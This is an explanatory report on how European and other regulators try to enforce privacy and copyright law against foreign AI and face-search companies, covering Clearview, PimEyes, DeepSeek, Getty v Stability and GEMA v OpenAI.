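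The usual justification for refusing to collect a foreign fine is that a fine is an exercise of state power. A court that collected one for a foreign government would be carrying out that government's policy in its own country, perhaps against a company whose conduct is legal there. The drawback of refusing is that a company can profit from breaking a law while keeping all its property in places where nobody will enforce it.

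Compensation claims by individuals might avoid the rule, because the GDPR lets people sue for harm and a court award to them is a private debt. But an American court would also ask whether the European court had proper jurisdiction over Clearview, and a company with no business or office in Europe would contest that.

A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities, had already warned that many countries don't recognise foreign administrative fines because they count as public-law matters. According to Solomon, the study suggested formal agreements between EU and foreign regulators, and treating serious violations as cross-border criminal matters. France has reportedly approached the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, about Clearview. The agency would act voluntarily and under its own law, and Solomon expects little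 help from an administration that has been protective of American technology companies.

The authorities have had more success against Clearview's European customers. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the service, and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations that they risk large penalties for using it. These measures can keep Clearview out of the European market, but they don't remove European faces from a database that American police search.

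Some officials never expected to collect the money. Two people at the Greek authority told Solomon that it had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic value, and a Greek official called this a strategy of "name and shame". Publicity may deter a company that cares about its reputation in Europe, but Clearview had already left the European market, and it isn't clear how much the bad publicity there has hurt it.

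### Making managers personally liable

Executives travel, and some own property abroad, so a few authorities and campaigners have turned to the people who run Clearview. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the authority would look into fining the managers personally. It confirmed the inquiry to Solomon in 2025 but refused to release documents about it. According to PPC Land, directors are liable if they know about the violations, have the authority to stop them, don't do so, and consciously accept the result. Clearview's directors would find it hard to claim ignorance after five fines. But a personal fine is no easier to collect from someone in New York unless that person keeps assets in Europe.

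noyb's criminal complaint goes further. The group filed it with Austrian prosecutors on 28 October 2025, against both Clearview and its managers. Article 84 of the GDPR tells member states to lay down penalties for breaches that administrative fines don't cover. noyb reads it as allowing criminal ones, and relies on section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act, which makes some data offences crimes. The advantage, according to noyb, is that prosecutors can act against managers and use the whole range of criminal procedure, including measures that work across the EU.

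Section 63 is fairly narrow. It covers people who use or pass on data they obtained unlawfully, and prosecutors must prove that the person meant to make an unlawful profit or to harm the people concerned. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, which just meets the threshold for a European arrest warrant. American extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be punishable by more than a year in prison in both countries, so Austria probably could not have an executive extradited from New York.

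In practice, the threat is that a manager who flew to Europe could be stopped at the airport. This might matter to someone with family or business there, but a manager can avoid the risk by staying away. Another difficulty is that Ton-That no longer runs the company, so prosecutors would have to work out who made which decisions, and when. No charges or formal investigation had become public by early December 2026.

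### Companies with something to seize

TikTok has a Chinese parent but a large business in Europe. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined it €530 million, mainly for unlawfully sending European users' data to China. The commission addressed its decision to TikTok's Irish company, which has staff and offices in Dublin, so TikTok could contest the fine but couldn't sensibly ignore it.

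Even so, collection is slow. Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only after a court has confirmed it or decided the company's appeal, and TikTok appealed its Irish fine. In Britain, the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for illegally processing the data of more than 1.4 million children under 13. TikTok lost an appeal over that fine only in August 2026 (Harris-Davison, 2026, *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*). A company with local assets can delay payment for years in court, but the authority still has assets to seize if the fine is upheld.

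Clearview behaves quite differently in the United States, where courts can enforce judgments against it. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In May 2022 Clearview settled an Illinois case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). It accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the act, and agreed to let Illinois residents opt out. Hamilton notes that Clearview has since offered the opt-out in other states whose new privacy laws required it, or stopped doing business there.

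Collecting money from Clearview has been hard even in the United States. Lawyers for a nationwide group of claimants negotiated with the company from 2022, and the first round of talks failed because Clearview couldn't afford a large cash payment. The mediator, a retired federal judge, said it couldn't pay a judgment even "in the tens" of millions of dollars. The two sides then agreed to give the claimants the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, payable if the company went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. The claimants' lawyers valued Clearview at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million.

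A federal judge approved the deal in March 2025, but the appeals court cancelled the approval on 13 July 2026. Members of the Illinois group were to get ten shares each, and people in most other states only one. Nobody had represented the people with one share in the negotiations. The court did not object in principle to paying claimants with a stake in the company. It sent the case back for further proceedings, so the claimants still have no settlement.

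The American case suggests that seizing Clearview's assets wouldn't have solved the European authorities' problem either. At October 2025 exchange rates, the fines from EU countries come to about $112 million, half of what the claimants' lawyers thought the company was worth. A court that enforced them all might have bankrupted Clearview before it paid much. American courts have been more useful for controlling what Clearview does and making it disclose information. Clearview gave the claimants' lawyers and the mediator confidential financial records, which no European authority seems to have obtained.

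### PimEyes and its changing address

PimEyes is a face search engine like Clearview's, but anyone can use it. A user uploads a photograph and sees where similar faces appear online. The company says it doesn't process biometric data and only compares images. It began in Poland, and in December 2021 Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian scholar of international relations, bought it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It has listed its seat at various times as Poland, the Seychelles, Belize and Dubai.

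PimEyes sells subscriptions to people in Germany, so it is easier to bring under the GDPR than Clearview. Marx, who had already complained about Clearview, complained about PimEyes to the Hamburg authority in July 2020. The authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, opened its own proceedings in May 2021 and warned about the loss of anonymity when it announced them (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, *Gesichtserkennung*, 2021). No fine from those proceedings has become public.

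PimEyes's changes of address complicated the Hamburg case. If the company had an establishment in Poland, the Polish authority could have taken the lead. According to noyb's log of the case, Hamburg said in August 2022 that the Polish authority wasn't competent without proof of an establishment there, and that Hamburg couldn't enforce a decision itself. noyb sent Hamburg information from the Polish company register in October 2023. Hamburg closed the case in November 2025, more than five years after the complaint. It considered PimEyes's conduct unlawful but took no action beyond an "information letter", on the grounds that the company was based in Dubai and didn't answer enquiries.

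Marx sued the Hamburg authority in April 2026, with support from noyb and the Chaos Computer Club. noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes* says the authority apparently never checked whether the addresses on the company's website were real. Hamburg closed the case without trying any of the steps noyb lists, such as freezing PimEyes's funds in Europe, ordering its service providers to delete data, or acting against Gobronidze directly. noyb is a party to the dispute and may be too optimistic about these measures. Nobody has shown publicly that PimEyes keeps money in the EU. But PimEyes charges European customers, whose payments have to travel through banks or card companies, so Hamburg had more enforcement options than the authorities pursuing Clearview.

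Why PimEyes moved is also unknown, but each new address gave the authorities another question to settle about who was responsible.

The EU's AI Act has since banned AI systems that build face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. The ban took effect in February 2025, but Germany didn't appoint an authority to enforce it until the summer of 2026, when it chose the Federal Network Agency. Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, found that PimEyes was still in business that October, selling German users up to 75 searches a day for €32.90 a month. The agency had received one complaint about PimEyes and wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

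## Can a regulator block an AI service run from abroad?

A regulator that can't collect a fine can still try to cut a foreign service off from its users. This can work even if the company owns nothing in the country, because the regulator can act through internet providers, app stores and users.

The best-documented attempt to block a foreign AI service concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023. Its free chatbot topped the American iPhone app chart within days of the release of its R1 model in January 2025. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) traces how data protection authorities in more than a dozen countries responded. The chatbot's data crosses only one border. When someone in Rome types a question, DeepSeek keeps the conversation on servers in China. But DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so other companies can run them too.

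### Three days in Italy

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two companies that run DeepSeek. According to Smalley's *Italy blocks Chinese AI tool DeepSeek over privacy concerns*, it asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, from what sources and on what legal basis, whether DeepSeek kept the data in China, and whether it scraped personal data from the web.

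The companies replied the next day. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said that they had not entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR didn't apply to them.

When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still opened. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on cyberattacks, but existing users could log in as before. The Garante concluded that the companies were offering a service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied to them under Article 3. The same day, it ordered them to stop processing those people's data. The breaches it found included an inadequate privacy policy available only in English, the storage of data in China without the required safeguards, and the lack of an EU representative.

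The Garante addressed the order only to the two Chinese companies. To obey it fully, DeepSeek would have had to block visitors with Italian internet addresses, as OpenAI did when the Garante acted against ChatGPT in 2023. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have done this. Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, examined the company later in 2025 and described its chat page as accessible from Italy since November 2023.

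The AGCM's own case, which went quite differently, concerned whether DeepSeek warned users about "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots make. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI ‘hallucination’* (2026) dates the opening of the case to June 2025 and its published closure to 5 January 2026. DeepSeek had already told another Italian authority that it wasn't in the Italian market. It nevertheless offered the AGCM commitments in September 2025 through lawyers in Milan, as the AGCM's *PS12942* (2025) records. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) notes that the AGCM accepted them without finding an infringement or imposing a fine. In April 2026 the AGCM (2026) reported that users now saw permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window.

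### Ten weeks in South Korea

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025. At the end of the month the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), emailed it questions, because DeepSeek had no local representative to write to. DeepSeek admitted that it hadn't taken Korean law into account when it launched worldwide, but it made no such admission in Europe.

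The PIPC found serious breaches. DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company in the group that owns TikTok, without telling users or getting their consent. DeepSeek's terms excluded children under 14, but nothing stopped them from signing up. Users couldn't opt out of having their prompts used for training.

On 15 February DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean stores at the PIPC's request. It named a local representative by the end of the month. On 17 March it let users opt out of training, on 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean, and on 10 April it stopped sending new prompts to Volcano Engine. The app returned on 28 April, after about ten weeks. The PIPC also told DeepSeek to destroy the data it had already passed on, and planned inspections at least twice a year.

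People in Korea and Italy who already used DeepSeek kept their access throughout, but Korea's PIPC got DeepSeek to change how the service worked. DeepSeek added a section for European users to its privacy policy in February 2025, but Christakis and Raj found no clear way in the December 2025 version for those users to opt out of training.

### Why DeepSeek treated the two regulators differently

One explanation Christakis and Raj offer is leverage. The PIPC had issued severe orders before, including one to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data in a case about the payments company Kakao Pay. But the Garante's 2023 order had also led OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off in Italy for several weeks, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, which OpenAI appealed. The AGCM also found that DeepSeek had no offices outside China, so Korea had no more assets to seize than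 Italy did.

Christakis and Raj also point to Korea's rules on accountability. Since April 2025, a foreign company with a business unit in Korea has had to name that unit as its representative, whereas the GDPR lets a company appoint any outside firm. This explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek well, because the company named its Korean representative in February, before the change, and apparently had no Korean unit to name.

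The remaining explanation is that DeepSeek may have cared more about Korea than about any single European country. Christakis and Raj give no figures for its users or revenue in either place. OpenAI's behaviour supports the general idea that a company cooperates to keep a market it values. In 2023 it had no office in the EU either, but it was selling subscriptions there, and it met the Garante's demands within weeks. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, so it had little income to lose in either Italy or Korea.

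The AGCM case suggests that how hard it was to comply also mattered. In Italy, with the same users to lose, DeepSeek resisted the Garante, which objected to storage in China, but settled with the AGCM, which wanted a warning under the chat window. Korea's PIPC demanded more than the AGCM, including a legal basis for sending data abroad, but it didn't insist on servers in Korea. It also told DeepSeek what to fix to return to the app stores, while the Garante issued its ban two days after its first letter.

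DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when these letters arrived, and Christakis and Raj acknowledge that it may have been overwhelmed. One company and a handful of regulators are too few to show which explanation is right.

### Internet providers and app stores

A state can order the internet providers in its territory to block a website. A provider can stop its directory of site names from returning the site's address, or it can drop traffic to that address. Users can avoid the block with another directory or a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through a different country. Providers can also block the wrong service, as happened in October 2024 when Italy's anti-piracy system cut off part of Google Drive for several hours.

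The GDPR gives data protection authorities powers over whoever controls or processes the personal data. An internet provider that only carries encrypted traffic to DeepSeek normally does neither, so an authority would usually need a court or another national law to make the provider block the service.

Blocking works better on a network with a single owner. The Pentagon began blocking DeepSeek's sites on its unclassified network on 28 January 2025, after staff had used the chatbot for about two days. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The order set no deadline, according to Punto Informatico's *Ban di DeepSeek in tutti i sistemi federali negli USA*. These measures protect government data but don't stop anyone else from using the service.

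Removing an app from the stores mainly stops new users. The app stays on phones that already have it, and the website still works, as the Garante found. Christakis and Raj also cite Microsoft research suggesting that some Chinese phones, including Huawei's, come with DeepSeek already installed, so their users don't need Apple's or Google's store to get it.

DeepSeek withdrew its own app in Italy and Korea, but in Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner tried to get the app stores to remove it. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to make its data flows to China lawful, stop them, or withdraw its apps from German stores. DeepSeek didn't comply. On 27 June the commissioner, in coordination with the authorities of three other German states, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

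The notices relied on Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to an online host and requires the host to assess the report and decide what to do. A notice doesn't oblige the host to remove anything. A host that does nothing can become liable, but only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. That test is reasonable for counterfeit goods but poorly suited to a dispute about international data flows. Apple and Google left the app up after receiving the notices.

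They may also have had doubts about Berlin's legal argument. The commissioner relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data outside the EU. In an analysis that *DeepSeek One Year Later* summarises, Christakis objects that a foreign company makes no "transfer" in the legal sense when it collects data directly from users in Europe. The European Data Protection Board takes the same view in its guidelines. But the commissioner also said that DeepSeek passes data to separate Chinese processors, which could count as a transfer under those guidelines. The Garante avoided the problem by relying on the GDPR's security rules instead.

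Christakis and Raj worry that notices like Berlin's leave app stores to judge complex privacy cases, and that an app could disappear in one EU country and stay available in the next. Both are real drawbacks, though the second already exists whenever national authorities act separately against a company that has no lead regulator.

### The EU representative and warnings to users

Under Article 27 of the GDPR, a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU usually has to appoint a representative there. Romano explains in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* that the representative deals with authorities and individuals alongside the company or in its place, keeps records of the company's processing, and has to give authorities the information they need. An authority can then deliver a letter to the representative without going through a consulate. Greece's attempt to serve its decision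 on Clearview through a consulate failed.

Greece's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek on 21 May 2025 to appoint a representative, and a week later the company named Prighter, a firm in Vienna. That was almost four months after the Italian ban. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may do better with narrow demands, where the breach is obvious and the remedy is a single step.

Having a representative doesn't give regulators much more power over the company. Prighter holds none of DeepSeek's servers or money, and under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a representative doesn't take over the company's liability. A representative also doesn't count as an establishment, so DeepSeek still has no lead regulator in the EU. Berlin's regulator sent its notices to Apple and Google a month after the appointment because DeepSeek still hadn't changed how it handled the data.

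The penalty for appointing a representative late can be modest. In July 2026 the Garante imposed a €158,000 fine on the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. The fine covered several breaches, including late appointment, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

Several authorities warned the public about DeepSeek. Luxembourg's authority told people never to enter personal or confidential data in the online service, Poland's recommended "extreme caution", and Lithuania's advised people to avoid the app or keep sensitive data out of it. The Dutch authority added that users who upload other people's data may be sending it to China without those people's consent.

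An authority can issue a warning within days, without the company's cooperation. But a warning helps only people who see it and can use another tool, and it leaves users to manage a risk the company created. Christakis and Raj cite no evidence on how many people followed the advice.

### The European cases by December 2026

The Italian order against DeepSeek was still in force a year after the Garante issued it. The Garante opened a full investigation alongside the order, and no later decision had become public by early December 2026, so the case has been pending for more than 22 months. *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*, Punto Informatico's July 2026 summary of the Garante's report on its work in 2025, lists the order but no decision after it.

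Several German state authorities began a coordinated investigation of DeepSeek in February 2025. No binding German order had become public by early December, and the app was still in both app stores there in January 2026.

Ireland has taken the least public action. Its Data Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek in January 2025 to ask how it handled data about people in Ireland, and no follow-up is publicly known. The commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries for the year, into a children's hospital, TikTok and X, but none into DeepSeek.

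Ireland's Data Protection Commission usually leads Europe's largest technology cases because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there. Humphries reported for Reuters that DeepSeek had not designated Ireland as its EU headquarters. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its voluntary programme for advising companies on AI products before launch. That programme is also built around companies with a European base in Ireland. The commission could still open its own case, as the Garante did.

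Chinese companies with an Irish subsidiary get much more attention from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In April 2026 it opened an inquiry into the fashion retailer SHEIN's Irish company, and it called data transfers to China a strategic priority in its announcement, *DPC Opens Inquiry into Infinite Styles Services Co. Ltd. (SHEIN Ireland)* (2026). But having a local company to pursue doesn't guarantee that the commission can stop the transfers. By June it was reconsidering its ban on TikTok's transfers to China after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

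### Did the measures reduce DeepSeek's use?

Christakis and Raj conclude from two sets of figures that regulation partly held DeepSeek back in the West but not elsewhere.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1 appeared. The rise started from a low level, because few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before R1. The figure counts model files that developers download to run themselves, not use of the chatbot that Italy banned. It also doesn't show how many people use the models, because one company can serve a million people from a single download, and an automated system can download the same model every day without anyone using it.

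The other figures are Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share, published in January 2026:

| Country | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |
| Ethiopia | 18% |
| Zimbabwe | 17% |

Microsoft found that use of DeepSeek was low in North America and Europe, and two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. It bases its figures for AI use in general on anonymised data from devices running its own software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and internet access. The adjustment must be large in places where most people go online with phones that run no Microsoft software. Even half of a very small market may also be only a few people. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, which is a reason for some caution about its estimates.

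Neither set of figures isolates the effect of regulation. DeepSeek's share is highest in its home country and in places where American services are restricted or absent, such as Belarus, Cuba and Russia. In Africa, price probably matters most. Christakis and Raj quote Bright Simons of Imani, a Ghanaian think tank, as saying that Africans can't afford very expensive alternatives to open models. Europeans and Americans could easily choose ChatGPT or another Western chatbot, and many employers banned DeepSeek without an order from any regulator. DeepSeek's share might have been low in Italy even if the Garante had done nothing.

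A better test would compare the use of DeepSeek in Italy with its use in a similar country without a ban, such as Spain, before and after 30 January 2025. Another could compare its use in Korea before and after downloads stopped there in February and resumed in April. Christakis and Raj report neither comparison. The worldwide growth is also weak evidence about whether the Italian order worked, because the Garante was trying to protect people in Italy and had no power over use in countries such as Ethiopia.

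### The same model on another company's servers

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. A company in Milan could download the weights, run them on servers in Italy and offer its own chatbot. The Garante's order wouldn't stop it, because the order covers only what the two Chinese companies do as part of the DeepSeek service.

This kind of rehosting began almost at once. Microsoft doesn't let its employees use DeepSeek's app, but within days of R1's release it offered the model to customers on its own cloud. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in January 2025 that India could host DeepSeek on Indian servers after security checks. Developers also build their own models from Chinese weights. Christakis and Raj cite a Stanford analysis in which 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese ones.

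A company in the EU that hosts DeepSeek's weights solves some of the problems that the Italian and Korean authorities raised, but not all of them:

| Problem | With a host in the EU |
|---|---|
| Storage of conversations in China | Solved, if the host keeps them in the EU and sends nothing to DeepSeek |
| No EU representative | Doesn't arise, because the host is established in the EU |
| Inadequate privacy policy | The host has to write its own |
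| No age check | The host has to build one |
| Training on users' prompts | The host decides about new prompts; past training remains in the weights |
| Personal data from the web in the training set | Unchanged |

Local hosting is largely good for regulators because it gives them a company they can inspect and fine, and it keeps users' conversations out of China. For a privacy authority whose main complaint is about storage, it may be a better result than a ban that leaves the original website open.

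Some governments object to the model itself, wherever it runs. In August 2025 the University of Idaho, citing US Department of Energy requirements, banned DeepSeek, including downloaded copies of the weights, from all devices the department owns. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it compared them with. If DeepSeek trained this tendency into the weights, running them in another country won't remove it, although the host could try to train it out.

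The training data is the hardest problem to fix. The PIPC found that DeepSeek trained its models on web material and users' prompts. The Garante asked about scraping in its first letter and never got a satisfactory answer. The host in Milan can't give one either, because it doesn't have the dataset. Whether the host is liable for training another company did in China is a separate legal question. The Garante would have to write to DeepSeek again to find out whose data went into the model.

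## Can a model be used in a country whose law would have forbidden its training?

The company in Milan that hosts DeepSeek's R1 downloaded the finished weights and did not scrape any websites or copy any books itself. If Italian law would have forbidden the training, that training took place in another country and ended before the company downloaded the weights.

An Italian court or regulator therefore needs something to act on inside Italy. The model's weights may be enough, if they still contain the personal data or copyrighted works used in training. Otherwise the authorities have to act against the model's answers, or make certain training practices a condition of selling the model. European courts and lawmakers have tried all of these approaches, and much of the law is still unsettled.

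### Personal data in the weights

A model can memorise and repeat parts of its training data. A chatbot that gives a politician's birthday without looking it up must hold that fact in its weights in some form. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority nevertheless argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, so breaking data protection law during training doesn't make it unlawful to use the finished model.

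Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common European position, which the EDPB gave in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects Hamburg's view as a general rule. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* quotes the opinion's statement that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Authorities therefore have to judge each model separately.

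According to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract their personal data with queries. The assessment covers every method that the developer or an outsider is reasonably likely to use. This probably makes the test harder for open-weight models to pass, because anyone can inspect their weights.

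The EDPB then considered what happens if the developer broke the GDPR during training:

| Situation | Effect on later use of the model |
|---|---|
| Personal data remains in the model, and the developer runs it | Authorities decide case by case. The breach counts against a developer that relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that weighs a company's needs against people's rights |
| Personal data remains in the model, and another company runs it | The other company has to carry out an appropriate check that the developer didn't build the model by processing personal data unlawfully |
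| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model. It still applies to new personal data, such as users' prompts, but the earlier breach doesn't affect that processing |

The Milan company runs a model that another company trained, so it would have to do the check unless R1 is anonymous. According to Mondaq's *Data protection and training AI models*, the check should cover where the personal data came from and whether anyone has found that the developer broke the law. Riskier uses call for a more detailed check. A company that skips the check may itself be unable to comply with the GDPR, even though a supplier trained the model.

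Without the dataset, the company in Milan can only read DeepSeek's technical papers and search for rulings, such as the Italian and Korean decisions on DeepSeek. The EDPB doesn't require certainty, but it sets no minimum for what a deployer must find out when a foreign developer won't answer.

The three situations assume that the GDPR applied to the training. It may not have applied if the developer scraped the web in a third country before it had any European users, because scraping for a language model may not count as "monitoring" in the way that Clearview's face database did. If the GDPR didn't apply, a deployer has no earlier breach of it to discover. The deployer would still need its own legal basis for any personal data in the weights, so an authority could object to the use without ruling on the training.

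Anonymising the model is another way to avoid regulation. A company could train on data it had no right to use, remove what the model had memorised, and let others run the result outside the GDPR. The authority could still fine the developer for the training, but might be unable to collect the fine. There is some protection because the developer must show that the model is anonymous, and without convincing test results the GDPR still applies to the model's use.

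The opinion's best-known application so far concerned Meta, which was training its own model. In June 2024 Meta paused plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the Irish commission asked for the opinion while reviewing those plans. Meta changed its notices and objection form and started training in May 2025, after a court in Cologne refused to stop it. France's authority, the CNIL, followed in July 2025 with guidance on how developers should test whether a model is anonymous and document the results. Neither example settles how much the company in Milan has to find out about training in China.

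### Getty Images and the imported model

Developers normally copy works onto their own machines to train on them, and copyright restricts such copying. But each country's copyright covers only acts in that country. Under the EU's choice-of-law rules, the starting point is that the law of the country where the training took place applies (Poesen, 2025, *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*).

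In London, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, alleging that Stability had scraped millions of Getty's photographs without consent. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training or development in the UK and dropped its training claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, the judge, Joanna Smith, later had the order state that the court hadn't decided the point. The case therefore leaves open whether training on copyrighted pictures in Britain is lawful.

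Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a rule meant for pirated goods. British law forbids people to import or deal in an "infringing copy" if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Without this rule, a pirate could press records in a country with weak copyright law and ship them to London.

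Getty argued that, under this rule, the weights were an imported infringing copy. If Stability had trained the model in Britain, it would have copied Getty's photographs there. Training produced the weights, which people in Britain could download.

The High Court ruled on 4 November 2025. Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so a downloaded file can fall under the rule. But Smith held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored or reproduced Getty's photographs, so they weren't an infringing copy, however Stability had made them. On this reasoning, someone who unlawfully photocopies a novel to write a review has infringed copyright, but the review isn't an infringing copy of the novel.

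Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Getty argues that the law requires only that making the article in Britain would have infringed copyright, not that the article contain a copy. It took this argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

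If Getty wins on appeal, anyone who brings model weights into Britain could have to ask how the developer made them, and a developer would gain little from training in a country with weaker copyright law. A company that downloads a model might be liable for copying it had no part in, but only if it knew or had reason to believe that the weights were an infringing copy. If Stability wins, training abroad will remain a good defence to a British copyright claim, as long as the model hasn't memorised the works.

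Getty did win a small part of the case. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with imitation Getty watermarks, and Smith found that some of these infringed Getty's trade marks. That claim concerned what the model produced for users in Britain, so where the model was trained didn't matter.

### When the model has memorised the work

A week after the Getty ruling, on 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich decided a case brought by GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters. GEMA had used simple prompts to get ChatGPT to output much of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that the memorised text in the weights was itself a reproduction under German law. It counted as a reproduction because a user could recover the words with a prompt, even though nobody could read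 them directly from the weights.

OpenAI argued that its models only reflect what they learn from the whole dataset, and that a user who asks for lyrics is responsible for the result. The court rejected both arguments and held that the EU's exception for text and data mining didn't protect OpenAI either. The exception lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out, but the court found that keeping whole lyrics in a model goes beyond analysis. This was a first-instance judgment, and OpenAI could appeal.

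The law firm Hannes Snellman writes that the British and German courts reached completely different conclusions. The courts also had very different evidence. Nobody showed the London court that the weights contained Getty's photographs, whereas GEMA could show the Munich court its lyrics on a screen. Stable Diffusion's first public weights fill about four gigabytes, and its developers trained it on more than two billion captioned images. This leaves under two bytes per image, far too little to store them all. A model can still memorise a few works that appear many times in the dataset, as popular lyrics do on the web.

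Under the Munich approach, a company that copies an imported model onto a server in Germany would also copy any lyrics inside it, and that copying happens in Germany wherever the training took place. GEMA didn't need documents from the developer's head office for its proof, because querying the model from outside was enough. The approach doesn't help a songwriter whose lyrics were used to train the model but never appear in its output.

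The EU's Court of Justice hasn't yet decided a case on generative AI. A Budapest court referred the first one, *Like Company v Google*, in April 2025. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites and accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. At the hearing in March 2026, the judges asked whether training abroad lets Google escape copyright rules (Preiss, 2026, *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges*).

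The Court of Justice of the European Union may not answer that question. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, its adviser on the case, recommended in his opinion of 3 November 2026 that it declare the questions about training inadmissible. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) gives two reasons: nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the special right of press publishers covers only "online use", which training isn't. Szpunar still discusses training, including training outside the EU, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but warns that some of these views are provisional.

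Szpunar thinks the text and data mining exception generally allows training. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes one of the limits: a developer may not take works from plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites. If the Court agrees with Szpunar, copyright will give developers less reason to move training out of Europe. Moving would still help a developer that wanted to use pirated books or ignore opt-outs.

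The rest of the opinion concerns Gemini's answers, for which the place of training is irrelevant. Gemini looks up news articles on the web while answering. Szpunar thinks Google may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets around a paywall, or if its answer repeats the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. The provider is responsible if this use is part of its business model or if it hasn't taken effective steps to prevent it. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who are still deliberating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

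### Copyright as a condition of entering the EU market

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs from text and data mining. This duty applies whether or not the model's weights contain a copy of a protected work. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's duties but not from this one, so it covers models like R1.

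Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, adds that the duty applies wherever the training takes place. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU "by applying lower copyright standards than those provided in the Union". MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the recital as a measure against regulatory arbitrage.

In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025), copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais objects that the recital stretches EU copyright beyond its territory. Copyright law regulates training according to where it happens, while the AI Act covers any model made available to users in the EU. A developer who legally copied books outside Europe might therefore have to follow European opt-outs, even though no European copyright law covers that copying.

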